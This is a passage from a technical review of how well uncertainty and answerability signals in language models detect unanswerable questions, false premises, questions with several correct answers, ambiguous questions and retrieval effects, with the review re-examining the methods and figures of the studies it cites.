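An AUROC of 0.98 on SelfAware may not show that the models represent answerability internally, because the dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different words. A probe could do well just by recognising that a question sounds philosophical. Wagner trained a classifier on only the words in each question, without using a language model, and it reached 0.87.

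Some models also detected unanswerable questions when Wagner asked whether they could answer. This version of P(IK) reached 0.88 with Gemma and 0.81 with Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 with the three Qwen models. So a model's output can contain information about answerability that is missing from the probability of its answer. This matters for teams that use a closed model, because they usually can't read its hidden states.

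To see whether the probe detected more than vocabulary, Wagner wrote factual questions about real countries and the same questions about invented ones. The questions about invented countries have no answer, but they don't resemble SelfAware's philosophical questions. A probe trained on SelfAware had an AUROC of 0.76 on the country questions, and a probe trained on the country questions had 0.64 on SelfAware. This suggests that the two kinds of unanswerable question share something in the hidden states, although Wagner ran the test only with Gemma.

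On the invented countries, answer confidence scored 0.90, higher than the transferred probe. Gemma was apparently less confident when it did not recognise a name. Answer confidence can therefore detect the unanswerable questions that make the model uncertain what to write. A team that tested it only on invented names would wrongly conclude that it detects unanswerable questions in general.

Another of Wagner's tests held the wording fixed and varied only the country. Across two models and questions about capitals, official languages and currencies, internal signals detected the "unknown" items with an AUROC of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for output signals. But these items were about real countries, such as the Comoros, that Wagner expected the models to know little about. The questions have answers, so the test measures missing knowledge more than whether a question can be answered.

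*ArcticAbstain*, the test in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), also controls the wording. It includes each multiple-choice question twice, once with the correct option and once with another wrong option in its place. The question is worded the same way both times, so the wording doesn't indicate which version the model is seeing. But the question still has an answer, so the test measures whether a model notices that the options are all wrong.

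### False premises in real questions

CREPE is a harder test for a probe that relies on vocabulary. It consists of questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where users request simple explanations. About a quarter rest on a false premise, and these come from the same forum and period as the sound ones. Wagner sampled 500 of each and tested the same five models.

| Signal | AUROC on CREPE, range over five models |
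|---|---|
| Answer confidence, trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question alone | 0.59 |
| Hidden states, classifier trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden states, classifier trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden states, difference between class averages | 0.74–0.78 |

Between SelfAware and CREPE, the AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.59 for words alone and from nearly 1 to about 0.7 for hidden states. Much of the success on SelfAware therefore came from features of that benchmark. But a classifier trained on SelfAware did almost as well on CREPE as one trained on CREPE itself, so some of what it learned carries over. The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones, so answer confidence was close to chance at telling them apart.

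An AUROC of about 0.7 isn't enough for a strict system. Wagner set thresholds meant to make the system answer fewer than 15% of false-premise questions. With those thresholds, it answered only 9% to 27% of the sound questions in the held-out set.

The objection about weak models may also apply to CREPE. The formula still holds, but the forum answers are long explanations, and Wagner had no labels for whether the models' short answers were correct. Without the models' accuracy, we can't tell how much of the low AUROC comes from questions they got wrong.

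If the two AUROCs on the right of the formula were the same on CREPE as on SelfAware, Gemma would need an accuracy of about 15% to produce the observed 0.49 for unprocessed answer confidence. Qwen2.5 3B and 14B would need just over 50%, which is quite possible. But Qwen2.5 7B would need about 5%, and Llama 3.1 8B should score at least 0.54 at any accuracy, slightly above its actual 0.53. For these two models, answer confidence probably separates the groups less well on CREPE than on SelfAware. The SelfAware estimates come from small samples, so this is only weak evidence, but labels for the models' answers to the sound questions would settle whether it is true.

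Classifiers trained on hidden states also beat those trained on answer confidence by a smaller margin on CREPE (0.13 to 0.21) than on SelfAware (0.32 to 0.45).

### Asking the model to check the premise

Telling a model to point out false premises can help, but it can also make the model challenge sound ones. Wagner tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on 120 questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. With an ordinary prompt, the model never explicitly challenged a premise. When told to point out any false assumption, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones. In one case it wrongly said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic.

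The instruction made the model challenge more questions without making it much better at choosing which ones. Wagner therefore used a probe on the hidden states to select the 35% of questions most likely to have a false premise, and gave the model the instruction only for those. Wagner compared this with giving it for a random 35%.

| Who gets the instruction | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: sound premises challenged |
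|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Every question | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Wagner says the precision of Llama's challenges roughly triples, but this is misleading if precision means the share of challenges that are justified. With equal numbers of sound and false premises, that share rises from 56% (74 of 131) to 75% (42 of 56). On the forum, where a quarter of the questions have a false premise, it would rise from about 30% to 50%, and the model would leave 58% of the false premises unchallenged.

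A model can also be right to challenge a premise but give the wrong correction. Wagner automatically compared Llama's explicit challenges to false premises with CREPE's reference corrections, and only 53% were confirmed as correct. Some of the rest were wrong, while others may have been correct but worded differently. If the same rate holds for the questions the probe selects, the whole procedure would give a confirmed correction for about 22% of the false premises.

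### Answerability as a direction in the activations

Researchers had found signs of answerability in hidden states before Wagner's experiment. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave models passages that did not contain the answer to a question. Simple classifiers trained on 800 examples could detect from the hidden states whether the passage contained the answer, even when the model then made one up.

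The prompt also strongly affected whether the models declined to answer. On questions from Google users, one model's F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions rose from 5.7 to 85.6 when the prompt mentioned that a question might be unanswerable. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a model catches with the share of its refusals that are correct, and here runs from 0 to 100. A failure to decline may therefore come from the prompt as much as from a lack of information inside the model.

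Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a single direction in the activations that represents unanswerability. They averaged the activations for unanswerable examples, did the same for answerable ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. They did this at several layers and token positions, and kept the direction that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable" when added to the model's activations. The score of a new question is the projection of its activations onto this direction:

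$$s=\mathbf{h}\cdot\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

Lavi and colleagues used passages with and without an answer to find directions in the model's activations, then also tested those directions on SelfAware and CREPE, where the model has no passage. With the original thresholds, F1 was 46–57 on SelfAware and 36–46 on CREPE. Resetting the threshold for each benchmark raised F1 to 71–79 on SelfAware and 59–62 on CREPE. Random guessing would give about 50 on balanced data, so the directions transferred only modestly to CREPE's false-premise questions.

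When Lavi and colleagues added a large multiple of the direction to the activations, the models declined 97% of unanswerable questions but also 95% of answerable ones. The direction clearly affects whether a model answers, but it may represent a tendency to decline rather than recognition that an answer is missing. The selection method favours a direction of the first kind, because it keeps the one that does most to make the model write "unanswerable".

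Some of the apparent errors came from the labels. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified examples and judged that 26 had the wrong label.

*Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions, using sparse autoencoders to break each model's activations into many features that are easier to interpret. Some features were more active when the model was unsure, others when it was wrong, and others in both cases. Switching off a single uncertainty feature lowered accuracy by as much as 10 percentage points, while switching off features linked only to wrong answers usually changed very little.

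This supports the view that being unsure and being wrong are different inside a model. However, the categories depended heavily on where Patel and colleagues drew the line between confident and uncertain answers. In the Llama model, only 7.5% of the features linked purely to wrong answers stayed in that category when the researchers moved the line to the median. Every question had a correct option, so the experiment does not show whether models have separate features for answerability.

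### How often models decline

Even if hidden states contain a useful signal, a model may not act on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These included questions with unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective answers or missing details. Another language model labeled whether each response declined to give a definite answer, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

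Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost none on medical cases with important details missing. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters did about equally well on average. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that scale does not remove self-consistent errors, although abstention and error detection are different tests.

Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. The drop occurred even in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models gave more accurate answers. On problems with missing information, they often invented the missing facts. Their reasoning expressed doubt more often, but they still ended with a definite answer. *Answering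 the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models also often failed to decline unsolvable problems, even though they had internal information about whether a problem was solvable.

A team that checks only the final answer may miss doubt that appeared earlier in the reasoning. But Kirichenko and colleagues found that counting every expression of doubt led to more false alarms, especially with a model trained to pause and question its own work. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped ordinary and reasoning models abstain without adding many false alarms.

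AbstentionBench tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o1. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 350 questions about quantum computing that contain false premises. One such premise is that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems, when it actually solves specific problems such as factoring integers. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 61.1%. The three models scored between 75% and 81% on ordinary open-ended questions about the same field. Even quite accurate models therefore accepted many false premises, although newer models have since replaced all three.

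Models do better when the answer is missing from a passage they are given. *SAGE-QA* (2026) found that frontier models wrongly answered 8.5% to 11.3% of such questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open-weight models without extra training. These tests measure whether models answer or decline, and a model that often declines correctly may still have a poor uncertainty signal on the questions it does answer.

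Models can also make the opposite mistake by treating a gap in their knowledge as a fault in the question. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked models about information on web pages published after a cut-off date, without letting them search. The questions had answers, but most of the models could not have learned them in training. In 32.4% of responses, the model denied the question's premise, and 9 of the 14 model families did this more often than they abstained. A system that counted every such denial as a correct refusal would tell users that real events had never happened.

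## Checking the signal on ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

A question can have several right answers because it is open-ended or because it is ambiguous. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" is open-ended, so "camel" and "scorpion" are both correct. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" is ambiguous, because a father and son of that name both played American football. The son had 91.5 sacks (tackles of the opposing quarterback) and the father had 69.5. An uncertainty score validated on trivia can make a model look ignorant on the desert question, even though it knows many desert animals. The same score can make the model look sure on the football question, even though it doesn't know which man the user means.

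The football question comes from the dataset that Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) built for *AmbigQA*. Annotators searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Google users. In a sample of 100, the most common causes of ambiguity were unclear references to events (39%), properties (27%) and people or things (23%). Annotators can easily miss a reading, so some questions labelled "clear" are probably ambiguous. They found several answers to 47% of the training questions, which usually had one annotator each, but to 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions, which had more.

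*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) collects 2,042 questions that are clear but have several correct answers, such as who judged the first season of a talent show.

### Why knowing more answers lowers the score

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, explain the problem with a short derivation. If a question has *N* equally good answers, and the model knows them all and has no favourite, it gives each a probability of 1/*N* (ignoring differences in wording). The simplest uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, so

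$$U(y\mid x)=-\log P(y\mid x)=-\log\frac{1}{N}=\log N$$

The score rises with the number of right answers, even though the model never makes a mistake. The table shows the effect of two thresholds that a team might have set on single-answer questions. The strict one rejects any answer with a probability below 30% (*U* above 1.20), and the loose one rejects any answer below 15% (*U* above 1.90).

| Right answers (*N*) | Probability of each | *U* | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
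|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | answers | answers |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.39 | declines | answers |
| 10 | 0.10 | 2.30 | declines | declines |

Semantic entropy has the same problem. "Camel" and "scorpion" fall into different groups, and the entropy over *N* equally likely groups is also log *N*.

A threshold loose enough to accept all these answers would also accept guesses. A model that gives each of four candidates a probability of 0.25 on a single-answer question also scores 1.39, but it is right only a quarter of the time. The model choosing among four desert animals is always right and gets the same score, so no threshold on this score can separate the two.

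Real models show the same pattern. Yang and colleagues found that the probability of the top correct answer fell as the number of right answers rose, while the combined probability of the top five stayed about the same. On questions about world knowledge, token entropy had an average AUROC of 0.75 for single-answer questions and 0.68 for those with several answers. The AUROC for agreement between samples fell only from 0.81 to 0.79, because the models were prompted to give all the answers at once. A model that can name all three judges will list the same three each time. If it is prompted for just one, it may name a different judge each time, and agreement will be low.

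Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, tested 15 methods on 12,000 factual questions. Accuracy rose with the number of correct answers, but estimated confidence fell. They propose combining the model's confidence in several likely answers rather than using its confidence in only one. In principle, this could also make a model look certain when it is guessing between four candidates, but they report that calibration on single-answer questions remained strong.

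### When the model picks one reading

Ambiguity can have the opposite effect. If a model interprets the name only as the younger Clay Matthews, it might answer "91.5" with a probability of 0.95. *U* is then 0.05 and nearly all the samples agree, but the answer is wrong if the user meant the father.

Even a model that considers both men may not abstain. If it splits its probability evenly between them, *U* is log 2, or 0.69, which is below both thresholds in the table. AmbigQA's questions have 2.1 distinct answers on average, so an even split would often give a *U* too low to trigger abstention.

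Yang and colleagues also compared their MAQA questions with AmbigQA's, using Llama 3 8B. The AUROC of token entropy was 0.81 on MAQA's world knowledge questions with a single answer and 0.70 on those with multiple answers. On AmbigQA, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.76. They attribute the smaller drop to the model picking one reading of the question and answering that. However, an answer counted as correct if it matched any accepted one, so the test doesn't show whether the signal can detect ambiguity.

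### Matched questions

Comparing signals across datasets is difficult because the questions also differ in topic, length and difficulty. Goloburda and colleagues avoided much of this by writing three versions of each question. They started from 592 MAQA questions and had GPT-5 rewrite each one:

- The single-answer version adds a detail that leaves only one of the original answers correct.
- The several-answers version asks for any one of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."
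- The ambiguous version removes a key detail from the single-answer version, as in "When was that building constructed?"

Graduate students checked every question and used Google to verify the single answers. The ambiguous versions needed the most work, with 218 edited and 26 rejected. The researchers dropped all three versions of a question if any one failed, which left 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

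They tested 20 signals on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Some signals used token probabilities, some used agreement between samples, and some combined both. For the other two, the model assessed its own answer, either by stating a probability or through P(True). GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's at least 98% of the time for each type of question.

The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) of the best signal in each family, with the highest value in each row in bold. The researchers calculated the ratio by rejecting up to 75% of the answers. The "ambiguous" setting mixes ambiguous questions with single-answer ones.

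| Setting | Model | Token probability | Agreement | Hybrid | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Llama | 0.608 | 0.680 | **0.741** | 0.427 |
| | Gemma | 0.587 | 0.531 | **0.623** | 0.437 |
| | Qwen | 0.570 | 0.467 | **0.584** | 0.572 |
| Several answers | Llama | **0.643** | 0.614 | 0.640 | 0.201 |
| | Gemma | 0.499 | 0.473 | **0.504** | 0.338 |
| | Qwen | **0.568** | 0.498 | 0.566 | 0.400 |
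| Ambiguous | Llama | 0.521 | 0.590 | **0.660** | 0.372 |
| | Gemma | 0.411 | **0.529** | 0.432 | 0.460 |
| | Qwen | 0.423 | 0.378 | 0.441 | **0.556** |
| All three types | Llama | 0.544 | **0.546** | 0.545 | 0.257 |
| | Gemma | 0.375 | **0.557** | 0.386 | 0.338 |
| | Qwen | 0.408 | **0.502** | 0.416 | 0.435 |

Hybrid signals did best for all three models on single-answer questions. On questions with several answers, token probabilities and hybrids were within 0.005 of each other. In the ambiguous setting, a different family of signals did best for each model. Picking the best signal after seeing the results also favours the larger families, since there were seven hybrids but only two forms of self-assessment.

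Agreement appears to do best when all three types are mixed, but for Gemma and Qwen this depends on one signal, the number of different meanings among the samples. Without it, the best agreement scores would be 0.379 for Gemma and 0.349 for Qwen, both worse than the hybrids. The signal is a whole number, so many answers tie, and the result may depend on the order in which the software rejects tied answers. The signal had no such lead in rank correlation with correctness.

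A team that chose its signal on single-answer questions could choose badly. With Llama, semantic density was the best of the 20 signals on those questions. It measures how much probability lies on samples close in meaning to the answer. On questions with several right answers it came twelfth, and its ratio fell from 0.741 to 0.528. One would expect this drop from the derivation, because the other right answers are not close in meaning to the one the model gave.

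The plain probability of the answer held up better. Its ratio barely changed for Llama (0.594 to 0.585) and Qwen (0.539 to 0.550), though it fell for Gemma (0.564 to 0.461). This is consistent with the derivation, because if every question has several right answers, all the scores rise and their order can stay much the same. A threshold set on single-answer questions would still reject too many answers, but the ratio doesn't measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

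The highest rank correlation between any signal and correctness was lower outside the single-answer setting for every model:

| Model | Single answer | Several answers | Ambiguous | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Gemma | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

Changes in accuracy explain only a little of this. Rank correlation with a yes-or-no label can't reach 1, and its maximum depends on the share of correct answers. For Gemma, a perfect signal would reach about 0.80 on single-answer questions and 0.73 on those with several answers, a much smaller drop than the observed one from 0.51 to 0.38. In the two mixed settings, the maximum is slightly higher than on single-answer questions, so changes in accuracy can't explain the drops there.

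### What "correct" means for an ambiguous question

Goloburda and colleagues counted a response to an ambiguous question as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. Llama did so for 19 of the 539 questions, Qwen for 4 and Gemma for none. The prompt probably lowered these counts, since it included the instruction "Provide only the answer". The counts are therefore weak evidence of how often the models would ask a user what they meant in an ordinary conversation.

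The grading also changes what a signal needs to distinguish. All 539 of Gemma's answers to ambiguous questions counted as wrong, so those questions alone provide no correct answers to rank above the wrong ones. The single-answer questions add 372 correct answers and 167 wrong ones. AUROC compares each correct answer with each wrong one, and in 76% of these pairs the wrong answer is to an ambiguous question. A signal can rank those pairs correctly just by distinguishing single-answer questions from ambiguous ones.

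If a signal had an AUROC of 0.85 for finding wrong answers to clear questions but could not detect ambiguity, it would score 0.24 × 0.85 + 0.76 × 0.50, or 0.58, in Gemma's mixture. A signal that perfectly detected vague phrases such as "that building" but could not tell right answers from wrong ones would score 0.24 × 0.50 + 0.76 × 1.00, or 0.88.

The lower ratios in the ambiguous setting are therefore good evidence that most of these signals are poor at separating ambiguous questions from clear ones that the model answers correctly. They don't show that the signals are worse at finding factual errors when a question is ambiguous. To test that, researchers would have to decide which reading the user meant, or accept an answer that is right under any reading. Qwen's stated confidence may have done well because it reflected whether the question gave enough information to answer it, or because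 the wording of the ambiguous questions lowered it.

The results for questions with several answers don't have this problem, because any right answer counted as correct.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The usual theoretical solution is to measure epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limits, should shrink with more data or a better model, while aleatoric uncertainty would remain even with a perfect model. A system could then abstain only when epistemic uncertainty is high.

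Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define the two for language models. Let *p*\*(*y*) be the true distribution over answers, and *p*(*y*) the model's distribution after grouping answers that mean the same thing. Then

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

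Suppose a model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each. If all four are right and equally likely, aleatoric uncertainty is log 4, or 1.39, and epistemic uncertainty is 0. If only one is right, aleatoric uncertainty is 0 and epistemic uncertainty is 1.39. The model's probabilities are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those probabilities can distinguish them.

Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for any distribution over *K* answers. If the true distribution matches the model's, epistemic uncertainty is zero. But if the only right answer is the one to which the model assigns the lowest probability, that probability is at most 1/*K*, so epistemic uncertainty is at least log *K*.

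They also explain why the same signals work on trivia. With one right answer, aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and epistemic uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer. If the model spreads its probability widely, the right answer can't have much of it, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. Low entropy usually means the model is right, provided it is accurate on average and often confident.

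Measuring disagreement between the models in an ensemble doesn't solve the problem. If each model puts all its probability on a different right answer, disagreement is as high as possible, but the average of their predictions may match the true distribution exactly.

Some researchers doubt that the two-way split suits language models at all. According to *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026), Kirchhof and colleagues argue that its definitions contradict each other in open-ended, interactive tasks. For example, textbooks call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, but a user can remove the uncertainty about Clay Matthews by saying which one they mean. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* instead separates ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge and randomness in how the model generates text.

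### Testing the estimators

To test their theory, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true answer distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA by counting how often Wikipedia states each fact. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?" they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives estimated probabilities of 67% and 33%. They call the resulting datasets MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*.

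They then measured how well each signal ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty. The scores work like AUROC, where a score of 0.5 is chance level. The ranges cover six models or, for the ensemble, several combinations of those models.

| Signal | TriviaQA (one answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
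| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Iterative prompting did little better than the other methods, although it was designed for questions with several answers. It adds earlier answers to the prompt and measures how much the model's next answer changes, assuming that it will change little if the model has learned the answers. Probes also did poorly, though the proof doesn't cover them because they use more than the model's output probabilities. Researchers had already seen similar failures to separate the two kinds of uncertainty in image classifiers.

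These results do limited damage to the case for using the signal for abstention, because epistemic uncertainty here measures how far the model's probabilities are from Wikipedia's, not the chance of a wrong answer. A model that says "Elsa" 98% of the time and "Anna" 2% of the time is always right, yet its epistemic uncertainty is 0.67. Its semantic entropy is only 0.10, which counts as misleadingly low in the test. A company that wants fewer wrong answers would be happy with that low score. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies with unlimited data.

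This explains how their scores can be close to chance even though the best signals in the triplet study had ratios of 0.50 to 0.64 on questions with several answers. The triplet study tested whether a signal finds wrong answers, which many signals still do fairly well.

### Adding a separate measure of ambiguity

In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) also tested whether uncertainty signals find wrong answers, counting an answer as correct if it was right under any reading of the question. Uncertainty predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on ambiguous ones. One ambiguous question was "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The game has 256 levels in total, but only 21 before the difficulty stops rising. An error predictor based on semantic entropy put the chance of error at 73.8%, because it treated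 the variety of answers as a sign of a mistake.

They then trained a classifier to predict ambiguity and used its output to adjust the error predictor. With Qwen3 14B, the adjustment raised the prediction-rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When they combined six signals, the gain was only 0.02 to 0.03.

It isn't clear that knowing about ambiguity caused these gains. The classifier's AUROC for ambiguity was only about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, yet its predictions often helped more than the dataset's own labels. On TriviaQA, the predictions raised the ratio of iterative prompting from 0.20 to 0.57, while the labels left it at 0.20. The classifier may have picked up other information about which answers were wrong. The researchers also chose their settings on the same AmbigQA and TriviaQA questions they used to report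 results, which somewhat inflates the figures.

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*, respond to the proof by Tomov and colleagues. They train two separate outputs on a model's internal representation, one to predict the model's errors and one to predict how much annotators disagree. The proof doesn't apply because neither output depends only on the model's answer probabilities. The two outputs were almost uncorrelated, compared with a correlation of more than 0.7 for standard methods. Uncorrelated outputs may still be meaningless, so they also check each one against its intended target. The method needs labels for ambiguity as well as for errors, and a team would still have to test both outputs on its own questions.

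In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) measure ambiguity from the possible readings of a question. They ask a model to list clarifications of the question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy over the groups. Earlier methods also generated clarifications, but then answered each version and measured how much the answers differed, so the result depended on what the model had learned. A model that has learned nothing about the older Clay Matthews may give the son's figure for both men, and because the answers match, the score doesn't reflect the ambiguity.

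Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. This changed the AUROC for detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA by up to 4.2 percentage points. Dropping the answers cut output tokens by a factor of 4 to 26 and raised the average AUROC across three benchmarks from 0.609 to 0.633.

An AUROC of 0.633 is still too low to decide reliably when to ask the user a clarifying question. Some of those questions would also be unnecessary, because different readings can have the same answer. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether you measure to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. The method also doesn't cover clear questions with several right answers. "Name an animal that lives in the desert" has only one reading, so its entropy over readings is zero. A team would need another way to recognise that "camel" and "scorpion"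 are both correct.

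## Checking the signal when the model is given documents

When a system adds documents to the prompt, the model can copy an answer instead of recalling one. Answer confidence then reflects how readily the text yields an answer, and not only what the model has learned. A simplified formula shows the effect. Suppose the model copies the answer that a document *d* suggests with probability λ, and otherwise answers the question *q* from memory:

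$$P(y\mid q,d)=\lambda\,P_{\text{copy}}(y\mid q,d)+(1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{memory}}(y\mid q)$$

Say λ is 0.9. From memory, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.20 on another, so a threshold of 0.80 separates the answer it has learned from the guess. If a document contains the right answer, the two probabilities rise to 0.995 and 0.92, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.75 to 0.075. If a document contains a wrong answer, that answer gets a probability of at least 0.90 on both questions. The 0.80 threshold would accept all these answers, right and wrong. Real models don't mix memory and text this neatly, but the same problem can arise whenever copying is easy.

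### Knowledge and support

A model may or may not know the answer from training, and the documents it is given may or may not support that answer, which gives four cases. When the model knows the answer but the documents don't support it, the right action depends on the product. A quiz app could still give the answer, but a legal search tool that has to back every statement with a document should not.

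| | The documents support an answer | The documents don't support an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the answer** | Answer and cite the document | Quiz app: answer from memory. Legal tool: search again or abstain |
| **The model doesn't know it** | Answer from the document | Search again or abstain |

Suppose a team has 25 questions of each kind and a signal that detects parametric knowledge perfectly. If the legal tool answers whenever this signal is good, it gives 50 answers, 25 of which no document supports. It also declines 25 questions it could have answered from the documents. A signal that is perfect at its original task is therefore no better than chance for deciding when this tool should answer.

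A team can build its own test of the four cases. It first asks each question without documents to see whether the model can answer from memory. It then asks the question again with a document that contains the answer, and once more with a similar document that doesn't. The team should measure how well the signal detects missing support separately for questions the model can answer from memory and questions it can't. The signal may work only for the second group, because memory can keep the model's confidence high in the first even when the document lacks the answer.

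A model can be somewhere between knowing and not knowing an answer. In *KScope*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models each question about 100 times in 20 different wordings, and used statistical tests to sort the results into five kinds: consistently right, consistently wrong, split between a few answers that included the right one, split between wrong answers, and no preference. Entropy can't always distinguish these. Answers split 45%, 45% and 10% show a model divided between two options, while a split of 60%, 20% and 20% shows a clear favourite, but both have an entropy of about 1.37 bits.

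Xiao and colleagues tested nine models, and all of them gave consistently right answers more often when they were given documents that contained the answer. But in a few cases the documents also led to more guessing, for example when a small Qwen model read medical abstracts. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the length of the documents caused this. Uncertainty can therefore rise even when the documents contain the answer.

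### How uncertainty should change when a document is added

Soudani and colleagues propose five constraints that a good uncertainty signal should satisfy, assuming that the document is true and consistent. In the first four examples below, the question is what Manchester United's stadium is called, and the document gives the correct name, Old Trafford.

| What the document does | Example | Uncertainty should |
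|---|---|---|
| Supports an unchanged answer | The model answers "Old Trafford" with and without the document | Fall |
| Contradicts an unchanged answer | It answers "Wembley Stadium" both times | Rise |
| Supports a new answer and contradicts the old one | It switches from "Wembley Stadium" to "Old Trafford" | Fall |
| Contradicts a new answer and supports the old one | It switches from "Old Trafford" to "Wembley Stadium" | Rise |
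| Has nothing to do with an unchanged answer | It names Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species* both times, and the document is about something else | Stay about the same |

They tested seven signals on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and concluded that existing methods satisfied only the first and third constraints, the two in which uncertainty should fall. The signals often fell in the second and fourth cases too, so they seem to have responded more to the presence of a document than to its content.

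The fourth case is the most worrying, because the model had the right answer and then gave a wrong one when it was given documents. With Llama 2 on Natural Questions (questions from Google users) and a keyword search engine called BM25, average semantic entropy fell from 5.48 to 4.68. (This version of semantic entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, so it can exceed the maximum of 2.30 given earlier for ten samples.) A second model judged which answers were right by comparing them with the retrieved documents. When Soudani and colleagues used the dataset's reference answers instead, the fall was smaller, from 4.90 to 4.46. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy did not fall, and a simpler entropy score that ignores meaning rose, as it should, from 0.95 to 1.33.

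The constraints compare uncertainty across two prompts, but a deployed system only has to rank answers to one kind of prompt. The averages for semantic entropy on Natural Questions, again with Llama 2, BM25 and the reference answers, show why this difference matters.

| Group of questions | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 4.66 | 3.93 |
| Wrong before, right after | 5.61 | 3.59 |
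| Right before, wrong after | 4.90 | 4.46 |
| Same wrong answer both times | 5.63 | 4.99 |

With documents, the two groups of right answers average 3.93 and 3.59, and the two groups of wrong answers average 4.46 and 4.99. The signal violates the second and fourth constraints, but it is still correctly lower on average for both groups of right answers than for either group of wrong answers. A threshold of about 4.2 would separate the right-answer averages from the wrong-answer averages.

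The problem comes from reusing a threshold that was set without documents. Without documents, right answers average 4.66 and 4.90, while wrong ones average 5.61 and 5.63, so a team might decline everything above 5.25. With documents, all four averages are below 5.25, so the system would accept a typical wrong answer, and AUROC would not reveal the problem.

The signals also tended to rank answers less accurately, so a new threshold would fix only part of the problem. In the paper's charts, AUROC was often lower with documents than without, except when the document was known to contain the answer. With a neural search engine, four signals had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on Natural Questions, 0.68 to 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.62 to 0.69 on PopQA across the two models.

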